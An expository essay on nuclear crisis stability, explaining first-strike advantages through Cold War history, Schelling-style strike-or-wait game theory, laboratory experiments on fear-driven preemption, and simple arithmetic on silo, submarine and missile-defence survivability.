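# Offensive arms buildups, crisis stability and the reading of rivals' intentions

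## Arms, crises and the fear of surprise attack

An offensive arms buildup is the growth of forces that work best when their owner strikes first. The subject took shape in the 1950s, after American analysts worked out that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of their country's nuclear bombers on the ground. Suppose two states with bombers that exposed are in a standoff over a city. Neither government wants a war, but if war is coming anyway, the side that attacks first can wreck the other's force and may leave it nothing to reply with. Each government watches the other's airfields, knowing that the other is watching its own for the same reason.

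The scene raises two questions. Does the buildup make attack tempting, even to governments that would prefer peace? And does it hide the rival's intentions, given that a frightened state and an aggressive one may well buy the same bombers? Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, faced both questions in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) when he considered missiles based close to the Soviet Union. If they were too exposed to survive an attack, nobody could count on them for retaliation, yet they would be very good for a surprise first strike. He thought such missiles would wrongly suggest that the democracies intended to attack, and would tend to provoke a war rather than deter one. But a Soviet planner had no way to check that the democracies had no such intention.

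### The vocabulary

A crisis is a confrontation in which war has not begun but the governments involved think it might. In October 1969, at the height of a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Acton (2013) uses this episode in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* to show how fear affects a military posture. An arms race is slower, with rivals building up weapons against each other over years, partly for advantage and partly for fear of falling behind. According to Colby and Gerson's edited collection *Strategic Stability* (2013), the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25 in 1951. Two years later, the United States had 1,169 and the Soviet Union had 120.

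Counterforce is the ability to destroy an opponent's weapons, above all nuclear ones, before the opponent can use them. William Borden argued for it as early as 1946, in a book that predicted a war between the two sides' air bases. He thought attacks on cities could wait until the enemy's air force was gone. A second-strike force consists of weapons that would survive a counterforce attack and could still retaliate. The standard example is the American Polaris submarine, whose missiles were hidden under the ocean. The first-strike advantage is how much better a war goes for a state if it strikes first than if its enemy does. Counterforce increases this advantage, while second-strike forces reduce it.

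Preemptive and preventive attacks are easy to confuse. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. President Eisenhower planned for this. He wanted American bombers in the air at the first notice of hostile Soviet action, because bombers that stayed on the ground might never take off. A state attacks preventively when the other side is growing stronger and will be more dangerous later. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, brought Eisenhower a study that recommended considering a deliberate war with the Soviet Union in the near future. He turned it down, and official policy that year explicitly rejected preventive war. He could accept preemption while rejecting preventive war because preemption was a response to an attack feared within hours, while preventive war was meant to avert a danger that was years away.

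### What "stability" means

The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that the word "stability" came from elementary physics. An equilibrium is stable if it recovers when something disturbs it, and unstable if it collapses.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains enough from attacking first to be tempted to do so. Equal forces are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West in which either man could kill the other, but the man who drew first lived. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would have much reason to draw early. Stability therefore depends on the forces that would survive a first strike. By Schelling's arithmetic, 200 bombers that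 are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons. Rivals can lack it and still have crisis stability. Schelling pointed out that two large and equal missile forces may be harder to disarm than two small ones, so an arms race could make the next crisis safer. He did not offer this as a case for arms races, and he called his example greatly simplified, but it shows that having fewer weapons does not always reduce the temptation to strike first.

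"Strategic stability" is the loosest of the three terms. Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, borrows a list of its uses from the American arms negotiator Edward Warner. At its narrowest, the term means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and at its broadest, a world or region at peace. The term is therefore not much use in an argument about, say, missile defence, because the two sides may mean different things by it.

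Acton therefore proposes a definition of stability based on a single motive. Deterrence is stable if neither party has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A state can change its posture in different ways depending on how much time it has. Within minutes or hours, a frightened state might fire its weapons. Over hours or days, it might raise their alert level, as Lin Biao did. Over months, it can move existing weapons somewhere safer or more threatening, and over years it can build new ones. Acton argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same reaction to vulnerability over different lengths of time.

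Acton deliberately keeps the definition narrow. A state might also use nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional war, and that danger calls for other remedies. Better-protected missiles and a reliable telephone line help against fear of a first strike, but they do little for a government that is about to lose its army. Some strategists have also argued that an opponent who fears a disarming strike will be more cautious in general, so a little instability strengthens deterrence. Acton wants a vocabulary that lets people debate that claim openly. But his definition leaves out opportunism. A state that could disarm its rival at no great risk might attack without being afraid, and crisis stability in the ordinary sense has to cover that temptation too.

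Analysts use the term first-strike stability for the part of crisis stability that depends on the weapons themselves, such as how hard the silos are and how accurate the missiles are. During the Cold War they built elaborate models to quantify these factors. Acton regards first-strike stability as necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because panic, bad advice and garbled messages, which do not fit into the models, can start wars even when forces are well protected.

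The slower side of the problem is called the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes others less safe. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin. According to Acton, this seems to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Moscow could see the deployment as repairing a weakness, but Washington saw it as a new threat, and the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War followed. The dilemma can arise even if one or both sides want more than safety. Soviet forces kept growing in the 1970s, long after they had become able to survive an attack, and many American observers concluded that Moscow wanted superiority. It is hard to judge from outside whether such a reading is right. The difficulty depends partly on two variables that the political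 scientist Robert Jervis later identified: whether attack is easier than defence, and whether the forces used for attack look different from those used for defence.

### Where the idea came from

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 influenced American thinking about the atomic bomb. By 1950 a government review of national strategy warned that two large atomic arsenals might incite war, since the Soviet Union could be tempted to strike as soon as it had enough bombs to cancel the American lead. The United States was far ahead in numbers at the time, but officials worried about where its bombers were based. Wohlstetter led a study of the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, and found that in a crisis the bombers would fly to overseas airfields within Soviet reach and wait there, close together and next to the fuel. These preparations for war would have made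 the bombers a better target. He calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent to those bases.

Safer bases would take years and a great deal of money. In the meantime, according to Colby and Gerson's history of the period, the answer was to watch the Soviet Union closely and launch first if an attack seemed near. That made some sense from the American side, but most American planners took several more years to ask what would happen if Soviet planners, whose forces were also vulnerable, came to the same conclusion.

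In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other from the air. This "Open Skies" plan was meant to let each side see that the other was not preparing an attack. Soviet leaders refused, arguing with some reason that an attacker would also want good photographs of a country's bases. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that meteors and electronic interference produced images on Soviet radar too. If both countries sent up loaded bombers on such evidence, he warned, the crews would meet over the Arctic and each would conclude that the war had started.

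Later that year the two blocs sent experts to Geneva for a conference on preventing surprise attack, which ran from 10 November to 18 December and produced no agreement. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of inspection, while the Soviet delegation wanted to remove what it saw as the sources of the danger. It asked for a one-third cut in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The preparations mattered more than the meeting. An American working group defined "stability" as freedom from the threat of surprise attack, and said it depended on how well each side's retaliatory forces could survive. Wohlstetter, who advised the American delegation, circulated a draft of his paper. Most of it concerned the weakness of American forces, but in one paragraph near the end he supposed that each side could disarm the other, and called that situation extremely unstable.

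Schelling had taken up the same danger some months earlier, in the spring of 1958, and made it his whole subject. He began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling concluded, against common sense, that a weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to strike first, while an accurate weapon aimed at enemy missiles does. He suggested that Americans should be glad if the Soviet Union had missile submarines that nobody could find, since a Soviet government sure of its own forces would have less cause to panic. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) argued that arms control no longer had to mean disarmament and could mean making both sides'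 retaliatory weapons more secure. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, later told puzzled senators that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union building protected forces.

The US Navy reached similar conclusions, though it was less impartial because it wanted to promote its Polaris submarine. Still, its chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, made a good argument that a force able to survive an attack gives political leaders time to think, so they need not act on a doubtful warning.

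All of this assumed that Soviet leaders would reason about vulnerable bombers as the Americans did. The Americans could not test that assumption, and they had almost no evidence about how Soviet leaders reasoned. Schelling and Morton Halperin nonetheless made the general claim in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that military technology, together with what each side expects of it, is one of the main things that determine how likely war is, and that the two superpowers were to some extent trapped by their weapons.

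Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, thinks the historical evidence for that claim is poor. Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but it followed a long political conflict that both governments knew might end in war. Historians have largely abandoned the view that mobilisation timetables forced unwilling governments into war in 1914. Britain and France ran the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century but never fought each other over it. Gavin also finds that Schelling argued both sides of the question. In July 1961, the year his book with Halperin appeared, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed that any nuclear weapons used in a conflict over Berlin should serve to raise the risk for the enemy rather than to win the battle. These doubts matter today because analysts now also apply the test of stability to cyber weapons and artificial intelligence.

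Gavin's cases are strong evidence against the idea that weapons cause wars by themselves. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that Acton draws from Schelling's work, that arms are neither neutral nor the only thing that decides a conflict. On this view, once a political quarrel has brought two governments to the brink of war, the forces they have built may decide whether they can safely wait. This still needs an argument, because it is easy to see how two nervous men with guns might frighten each other into shooting, but much less obvious that calm governments would do the same. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, set out to find whether two rational players who both understood their predicament could reason their way into a war that neither wanted.

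## How an advantage in striking first makes a crisis unstable

In the fear that Schelling described, each side's alarm might add to the other's until one of them attacked. Economists call this kind of amplification a multiplier. Schelling found that calculation alone could not produce a multiplier if each side knew how likely the other was to attack without good reason. When the sides lack that knowledge, their alarm can again build in this way.

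### Striking and waiting

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to strike or wait, and neither knows what the other has decided. If both wait, there is peace and neither loses anything. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker loses F and the victim loses a larger amount, S. If both strike, each has an even chance of landing the first blow, so each expects to lose the average, (F + S)/2. These losses include everything a government dislikes about a war, from dead citizens to lost territory. Neither government wants a war, because F is above zero, but each would rather start one than suffer the first blow, because S is larger than F.

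Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. A government that waits expects to pay pS, and one that strikes expects to pay (1 − p)F + p(F + S)/2. Some rearranging shows that striking is cheaper when

p > 2F/(F + S).

If S is 100 and F is 80, a first strike does the attacker little good, and the threshold is 160/180, or 0.89. A government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking became the better choice. If F is 30 instead, the threshold falls to 60/130, or 0.46. The government still thinks a war it starts is much worse than peace, but it can do better by striking even when it believes the rival will probably hold back.

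The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to S. If new weapons double the losses from war for both attacker and victim, it does not change. More destructive weapons therefore discourage preemption in this game only if they increase the attacker's losses proportionally more than the victim's.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling set up the same game with gains instead of losses. Peace was worth 1, a successful surprise attack h, being surprised −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. His threshold was 1 − h, which is the formula above on a different scale. He then gave each player a background chance of attacking when he should not, through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both players knew these chances.

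Schelling worked an example with h at 0.5, which puts the threshold at one half. With a background chance of 0.2 on each side, waiting was worth 0.64 to each player and attacking only 0.4, so both waited. With a chance of 0.8 on each side, both attacked. If only one player's chance was that high, the other attacked to forestall him, and the first player, expecting this, attacked too. Schelling found that the risk of war either stayed at the background level or jumped to certainty. He got the same result when the players took turns, so fears about the other side's fears did not change the outcome.

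A government can therefore gain by weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, as long as the rival can see it do so. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used a similar calculation to judge real weapons. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called the threshold the "critical risk". He assumed that a government that strikes gets the first-strike outcome whatever its rival does, so the threshold is F/S, or 0.8 and 0.3 in the two examples. His test case, which had also worried Wohlstetter, was American missiles on exposed sites close to the Soviet Union. These missiles would do little to disrupt a well-planned Soviet attack, but they would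 make an American first strike more damaging, which would lower the Soviet critical risk. They would also make striking first more attractive to Washington, which would give Moscow more reason to expect an attack. Submarines and protected missiles raise the rival's critical risk because they reduce what it can gain by going first. Ellsberg added, without working it out, that the interaction of the two sides' fears matters most when both critical risks are low.

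### When neither side can read the other

A government with no idea whether its rival will strike might put the chance at one half. It would then strike if its threshold was below one half and wait if it was above. With S at 100, the threshold is one half when F is about 33, so the government would strike when F is 30 and wait when F is 80.

Game theorists arrive at the same dividing line without assuming such complete ignorance. Suppose that F is the same for both governments, but each has only its own slightly wrong estimate of it. A government whose estimate is below zero thinks that starting a war is better than peace, so it strikes whatever it expects the rival to do. A government whose estimate is just above zero would rather have peace, but it knows there is nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is just below zero. Its threshold is far lower than that, so it strikes as well.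 A government with a slightly higher estimate could be attacked by either of these, so it strikes for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher estimates until it reaches governments whose threshold is one half, because an even chance of attack is no longer enough to make them strike.

Governments that think F is larger than S would never strike. In the same way, this reassures governments with slightly lower estimates of F, which in turn reassure those with still lower estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet where F is about 33. When F is 30, both governments therefore strike, even though both would prefer peace and could have kept it if they had known the figures exactly.

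Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel applied this reasoning to war in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010). In their model, larger stocks of weapons always make peace easier to keep when both sides know the situation precisely. When the two sides have slightly different information, more weapons can make peace easier or harder to keep, because they strengthen deterrence but also make it more dangerous to hold back if the other side attacks. Unequal military strength can also favour peace in the model.

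Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied doubt about a rival's character in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Their players choose whether to buy weapons rather than whether to fire them, but the structure is much the same. Each player knows how inclined he is to arm, but his rival does not. Nearly all players would like both sides to refrain, and a few would arm whatever the other did. Fear of these few leads players who were almost undecided to arm, which in turn frightens the next most nervous, and under some conditions everybody arms. Schelling could not produce this multiplier effect with his rational players. If the chance of meeting a rival who would arm regardless is small enough, exchanging messages beforehand can bring the risk of an arms race close to zero, even though the messages don't themselves affect the players' payoffs.

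If the members of a cabinet privately think "it could go either way", they will act as if they had reasoned through dozens of such steps. It is hard to believe that any cabinet actually reasons that far, and Schelling himself doubted that anyone had the stamina for many rounds of "he thinks that I think".

### How warning systems amplify fear

Schelling found a multiplier of his own when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. Its operators must decide how much evidence they need before concluding that an attack is under way. If they require very little, they will catch nearly every real attack but will eventually mistake something harmless, such as a seagull, for a bomber. If they require a great deal, they risk missing a real attack.

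A government that grows more worried about attack will require less evidence that one is coming before it strikes first, which makes it more likely to strike by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and requires less evidence too. Each government becomes more likely to start a war, though neither has decided to. Depending on how strongly each reacts to the other, the risk either levels off at a higher level or keeps rising.

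Even where this mutual alarm stops growing, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to be less quick to attack on a warning. In the symmetrical version of the model, if both sides must have the same warning system and peace is better than a successful surprise attack, they do best with no warning system, because neither can then attack in response to a false alarm. But an agreement to be less quick to attack is hard to police without dismantling the equipment. The evidence each side requires before attacking depends on its orders and on how long its people will wait to be sure, and the other side can observe neither. Schelling therefore preferred changes that both sides could see, such as forces with little capacity for surprise. He also suggested that the richer side might pay for better warning equipment for the other. Both sides have less incentive to relax if either has a third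 enemy to watch.

### War as a failed bargain

In the strike-or-wait game, two governments that both want peace can have it by waiting. In most crises they are also in dispute over something, and to keep the peace they must divide it in a way both will accept. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and they could agree on the likely result without fighting. One of its answers concerns first-strike advantages.

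Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting a war, whoever wins. Each has a 0.6 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.4 chance if it is struck first. A surprise attack is worth 0.6 − 0.15, or 0.45, to whichever state makes it. Each will leave the other alone only if it gets at least 0.45 of the territory, so a peaceful division can give either state anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

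Now suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if it is struck first. A surprise attack is then worth 0.55 to each state, so together they demand 1.10 of a territory worth 1, and no division can satisfy both. In general, a peaceful deal exists only if the gap between these two chances is smaller than the two sides' combined war costs. Those costs are 0.3 here, so a deal exists in the first case, where the gap is 0.2, but not in the second, where it is 0.4.

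Whatever the division, at least one state would gain by attacking a rival it knew to be peaceful, so this failure does not come from fear. In the terms of the earlier game, that state's F is below zero. Fearon's condition therefore covers the opportunism that Acton's definition of stability left out, and it is much harder to meet than Schelling's threshold for war.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a lesson on a teaching website, concludes that wars of this kind should be rare because the advantage of going first seldom exceeds the cost of fighting. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of settlements that both sides would accept. With no first-strike advantage, the states in the example could have settled on any share from 0.35 to 0.65. An advantage of 0.2 removes two thirds of that range. A state that misjudges its rival's resolve is then more likely to demand something the rival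 will refuse, and historians may not recognize the resulting war as preemptive.

The first game, with its separate costs F and S, suits a disarming nuclear strike better than the bargaining version does. The bargaining version treats the cost of war as fixed, whereas the main purpose of such a strike is to reduce what the attacker suffers.

### The option of giving way

Robert Powell objected in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) that a game can contain first-strike advantages and still be completely stable. The simple table lets a government only strike or wait, but in a real crisis it can usually also back down.

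Suppose that a government can end the danger by backing down, at a loss of 20 in influence and territory. Let F be 30 and S be 100, the case in which a 0.46 chance of attack was enough to make striking the better choice. A frightened government will now never strike, however likely it thinks an attack is, because it loses 20 by backing down and at least 30 by striking. Its rival can work this out and has no surprise attack to fear. Neither side has a reason to strike first, even though the advantage of doing so is as large as before.

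The result holds only if even a successful first strike is worse than losing the crisis. If backing down meant a loss of 50 instead of 20, a government that put the chance of an attack at one half would again prefer to strike, since its average loss would be 47.5 from striking and 50 from waiting. The government must also have time to concede before the missiles arrive, and its rival must accept the concession and stop there. Leaders must also control their forces, because conceding does not protect against a launch that nobody ordered.

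These conditions are plausible for two nuclear powers in a dispute over a distant ally, but much less so for a government that expects the victor to destroy it. A state may also deliberately undermine them to make its rival back down first. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official under Kennedy, saw this problem in Schelling's idea of firing a few nuclear weapons as a warning in a crisis over Berlin. In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, Nitze imagined one side using three weapons, the other answering with six and the first replying with twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantage of a real first strike.

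### Putting a number on it

In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), the RAND analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler tried to quantify these ideas. They estimated how bad the outcome would be for each superpower if it struck first (F) and if it were struck first (S), based on calculations of how many missiles would survive an attack. They then divided F by S for each country and multiplied the two ratios together. A result close to 1 meant that neither side gained much by going first. If F is 80 and S is 100 for both countries, the index is 0.64. If F is 30 and S is still 100, the index is 0.09.

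Such an index lets planners compare one set of forces with another, but multiplying the ratios can hide differences between the two countries. Ratios of 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.09, and so do ratios of 0.9 and 0.1. In the strike-or-wait game, the equal ratios mean that each country would need to be 46 percent sure of an attack before striking. With the unequal ratios, one country would need to be 95 percent sure and the other only 18 percent.

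The index also contains no estimate of p, the chance each side gives to an attack by the other. Their RAND colleague Paul Davis thought omissions of this sort were serious. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he began by writing short stories in which a national leader plausibly decides to launch a nuclear attack, then compared them with psychological research on bad decisions and sorted the leaders' reasons into a diagram. Most of the reasons had more to do with desperation and fatalism than with calculation. The leaders came to believe that total war was inevitable and close, that the enemy was almost certain to go first, or that going second would be far worse. Only the last of these beliefs concerns what an index of forces measures, while the first two are about p.

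Davis also expected leaders in a crisis to focus on the best or worst case, whereas peacetime analysts work with averages. He still thought forces mattered. He wanted weapons that could survive an attack, and he hoped leaders would remember that even a first strike could not save their country from ruin, meaning that F is close to S. He also noted that political leaders are seldom overawed by technical calculations and tend to consult widely. He conceded that his models could not be validated empirically. The same caution applies to this kind of modelling in general, including the Kent and Thaler index, which has never been tested against a nuclear war.

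### Fear in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain, though they cannot reproduce a nuclear crisis. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings and most future income and could no longer strike back. Four versions of the game distinguished spite from the fear of spite. Players strongly feared nastiness in others, though they showed no pure nastiness themselves, and trust between them could reduce hostility considerably. According to a later paper by Abbink and two other colleagues, as many as 80 percent of the players struck.

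Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) used a simpler design. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither pressed, both kept the money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, while the other lost 1,000 yen and the power to respond. Almost half the players pressed. When the experimenters disabled the other person's button, so that there was nothing to fear, only one player out of 26 pressed. This is strong evidence that most of those who pressed in the original game acted out of fear.

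*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and a smaller loss for the victim. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defence". This time 19.3 percent pressed the button, and it made no difference whether the other player belonged to the same group. The experimenters had formed the groups by asking people whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) used an even smaller loss in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, and about 40 percent pressed when one person faced another.

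These games have rules close enough to those of the strike-or-wait game that the threshold formula applies, assuming that players who both press are equally fast.

| Year | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold | Share that struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 0.18 | almost half |
| 2016 | 100 yen | 400 yen | 0.40 | about 40% |
| 2017 | 100 yen | 500 yen | 0.33 | 19.3% |

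In 2013 the attackers were right to be afraid, because almost half the players were ready to press and striking was the better bet for anyone. In 2017 the frightened players were mistaken and lost money on average by pressing, while in 2016 pressing made little difference. The year with the lowest threshold had the most attacks, as the theory suggests, but the other two years were in the wrong order. The number of attacks evidently depends on something besides the payoffs, perhaps on what a particular group of students expects of one another. *Preemptive Strikes* provides better evidence on expectations because its experiments varied the risk of attack within the same game. Players struck more often when the risk was higher, and in one experiment part of the effect came from a loss of hope.

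Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play as a single side. A group facing one person struck about twice as often as the sides in the other conditions. The experimenters had instead predicted that people would be more afraid of a group and strike it more often. They suggest that a group facing one person had more to lose in total, or wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would panic.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race. Over 12 rounds each player earned a few dollars a round and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined both. Nobody could make money by striking, so purely selfish players who trusted each other's reasoning would have bought no rockets and never attacked.

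Thirteen of the 29 pairs ended in a strike. In 17 pairs one player got ahead at some point, and nine of these leaders struck as soon as they led by one rocket. In the other 12 pairs both players bought a rocket every round, stayed level to the end and never struck. This fits the theory of second-strike forces well, though staying level cost each of these players 12 dollars.

The experimenters then gave one player half a rocket more at the start, so that the two could never be level, and 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike. This need not contradict Chassang and Padró i Miquel's finding that inequality can favour peace, because 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while 7 of the 9 peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half. A small lead was dangerous, perhaps because the leader expected to lose it. When the unequal players could also bargain each round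 over an extra seven dollars, only 7 of 26 pairs ended in a strike.

Strikes were rarest when players started level but could not see each other's rockets. They occurred in only 3 of 29 pairs, and one of those was an admitted mistake. Doubt made these players more cautious, whereas in the theoretical models it made people more dangerous. In the models, people have a reason to strike early because they doubt a rival's intentions, but these players had a reason to wait because they were unsure whether a strike would work.

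Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that only aggressive people start fights. They are weaker evidence about governments, because most of the players were students risking small sums against strangers. The players could not negotiate, except over the seven dollars, and none of them could end the danger by backing down, an option that Powell's argument requires.

### The historical record

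Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that first-strike advantages do not often cause wars. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) identified only three preemptive wars in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

The Six-Day War of 1967 is a clearer case of a state striking first for fear of being struck than the First World War or China's entry into the Korean War. Historians dispute the role of fear in July 1914, and China entered a war that was already under way, as American-led forces approached its border. In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, ordered out the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and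 within hours destroyed most of its air force on the ground. Aircraft parked in the open are a valuable target for whoever strikes first, and Israel's own planes would have been exposed to the same kind of attack.

Yet Israel waited about two weeks after Egypt closed the straits, and tried diplomacy first. It is also unclear how likely an Egyptian attack was. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in June 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Egypt was about to attack. If he was right, even the best example of a preemptive war was partly a war of choice, in which Israel weighed the closed straits and its reputation for deterrence along with the fear of an attack.

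The Carnegie Council essay argues that such wars are rare because governments can seldom tell whether a rival is mobilising to attack or to defend itself, so they are seldom sure enough to strike. In the game, this means that p rarely reaches the threshold. This explanation is reasonable for the past, when thresholds were probably high. But if the possibility of a disarming strike pushed the threshold below one half, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to wait.

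The count is open to dispute. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, argues that people forget preemptive and preventive wars because they do not want to credit dictators with genuine fear or admit that democracies have planned to start wars. The argument has some merit, but it combines preemptive wars with preventive ones, and adding preventive wars to the count would not show that fear of an imminent attack is a common cause of war.

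More fundamentally, Gavin finds the historical evidence for the whole theory thin. He thinks policymakers in the 1950s saw both Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 as attacks without warning, although signs of the invasion had been visible for months. Attacks unconnected to any political quarrel are extremely rare. Gavin argues that if wars come from political decisions, asking what governments should have done politically is more useful than studying their weapons.

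This exposes a gap in the strike-or-wait game, which takes p as given although p is usually the product of years of diplomacy. But the threshold still matters even if politics explains p. The same quarrel, with the same mutual suspicion, could end peacefully if both sides had submarines at sea but violently if both had bombers on open runways.

Defenders of the theory can also reply that preemptive wars may be rare because governments understand the danger. Leaders who know that a crisis could escalate beyond their control may avoid it or back down early, and they may spend heavily on forces that can survive an attack. The superpowers did all of these things during the Cold War. If such precautions worked, they would have prevented the wars that Reiter was trying to count.

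This reply is hard to test because it can explain almost any period of peace. Testing it requires cases in which the precautions were missing, and the 1950s come closest. American bombers were exposed for much of that decade and Eisenhower had plans for preemption, yet neither superpower struck. That counts against the idea that exposed forces are enough to cause a war. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in a severe crisis, because neither government was convinced then that an attack was hours away.

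The record for nuclear powers is too short to conclude much more. If the risk of nuclear war had been one percent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been about 46 percent.

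## When an arms buildup favours the attacker

Two weapons with the same cost and explosive power can differ in whether they give an advantage to the side that strikes first. In the strike-or-wait game, this difference shows up in F, what a government loses by striking first, and S, what it loses by being struck first. Simple arithmetic on missiles in underground silos shows how a buildup can widen or narrow the gap between F and S.

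### Counting what survives

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying a silo. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the pair has a 0.96 chance of destroying the silo.

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has enough to aim two warheads at each of only 50 silos. Firing them all would destroy 48 missiles on average, leaving the attacker with none and the rival with 52. Aiming one warhead at each of the 100 silos would destroy 80 on average, but the attacker would still have none left and the rival would have 20.

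If each missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos using only 20 missiles. The strike destroys 96 missiles and leaves the attacker with 80 against its rival's 4. Neither side has added a missile, but each missile can now hit more silos and is also a more valuable target, because two warheads can destroy the ten it carries. Even three warheads per missile are enough for the attacker to destroy more missiles than it uses, since each warhead destroys 0.48 enemy missiles.

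Submarines remove most of the attacker's advantage. If each side keeps 50 missiles in silos and 50 on submarines at sea that nobody can find, the attacker can destroy 48 of the silo missiles and still face 52. Submarines in port are more vulnerable, since one warhead might destroy several of them. A submarine missile accurate enough to hit silos adds to its owner's ability to destroy enemy missiles as well as its ability to retaliate.

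The survival of mobile launchers depends on how well the attacker can track them. Suppose a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, and a launcher can drive up to 20 kilometres before the warhead arrives. An attacker that knows only the starting point has to cover a circle with about 44 times the area that one warhead can destroy. Roads and terrain would reduce that area, and good tracking, including AI-aided tracking, could reduce it to what one or two warheads can cover. Launchers parked in their garrisons in peacetime are easier targets than silos, and sending them out in a crisis may look like preparation for an attack.

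Missile defence can favour either the attacker or the side attacked, depending on what it guards. Suppose each side has 40 interceptors that never miss. If they guard cities, they are almost useless against a surprise attack with 1,000 warheads, because 960 get through. But if one side strikes first with ten-warhead missiles, its rival has only 40 warheads left, and the interceptors can stop them all. A small defence of cities could therefore protect a country only if it strikes first. If the interceptors guard missile silos instead, they can save 20 silos by stopping both warheads aimed at each, as long as the attacker doesn't know which 20 are defended.

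| Forces on each side | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Warheads that can still hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in silos, one warhead each | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| 100 in silos, ten warheads each | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| 50 in silos and 50 at sea, ten warheads each | 10 | 52 | 520 |
| 100 in silos, ten warheads each, interceptors guarding cities | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 in silos, ten warheads each, interceptors guarding silos | 20 | 23 | about 230 |

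The top two rows leave nearly the same number of warheads for retaliation, so it isn't obvious that multiple warheads make a first strike more attractive. In the 1970s Paul Nitze argued that they did, because an attacker with 800 warheads in reserve could threaten the victim's cities, and the victim's leaders might surrender rather than fire the few weapons they had left. His critics replied that no sane government would risk its own cities on the chance that the victim would surrender. Forty nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for any country, and F would remain very high.

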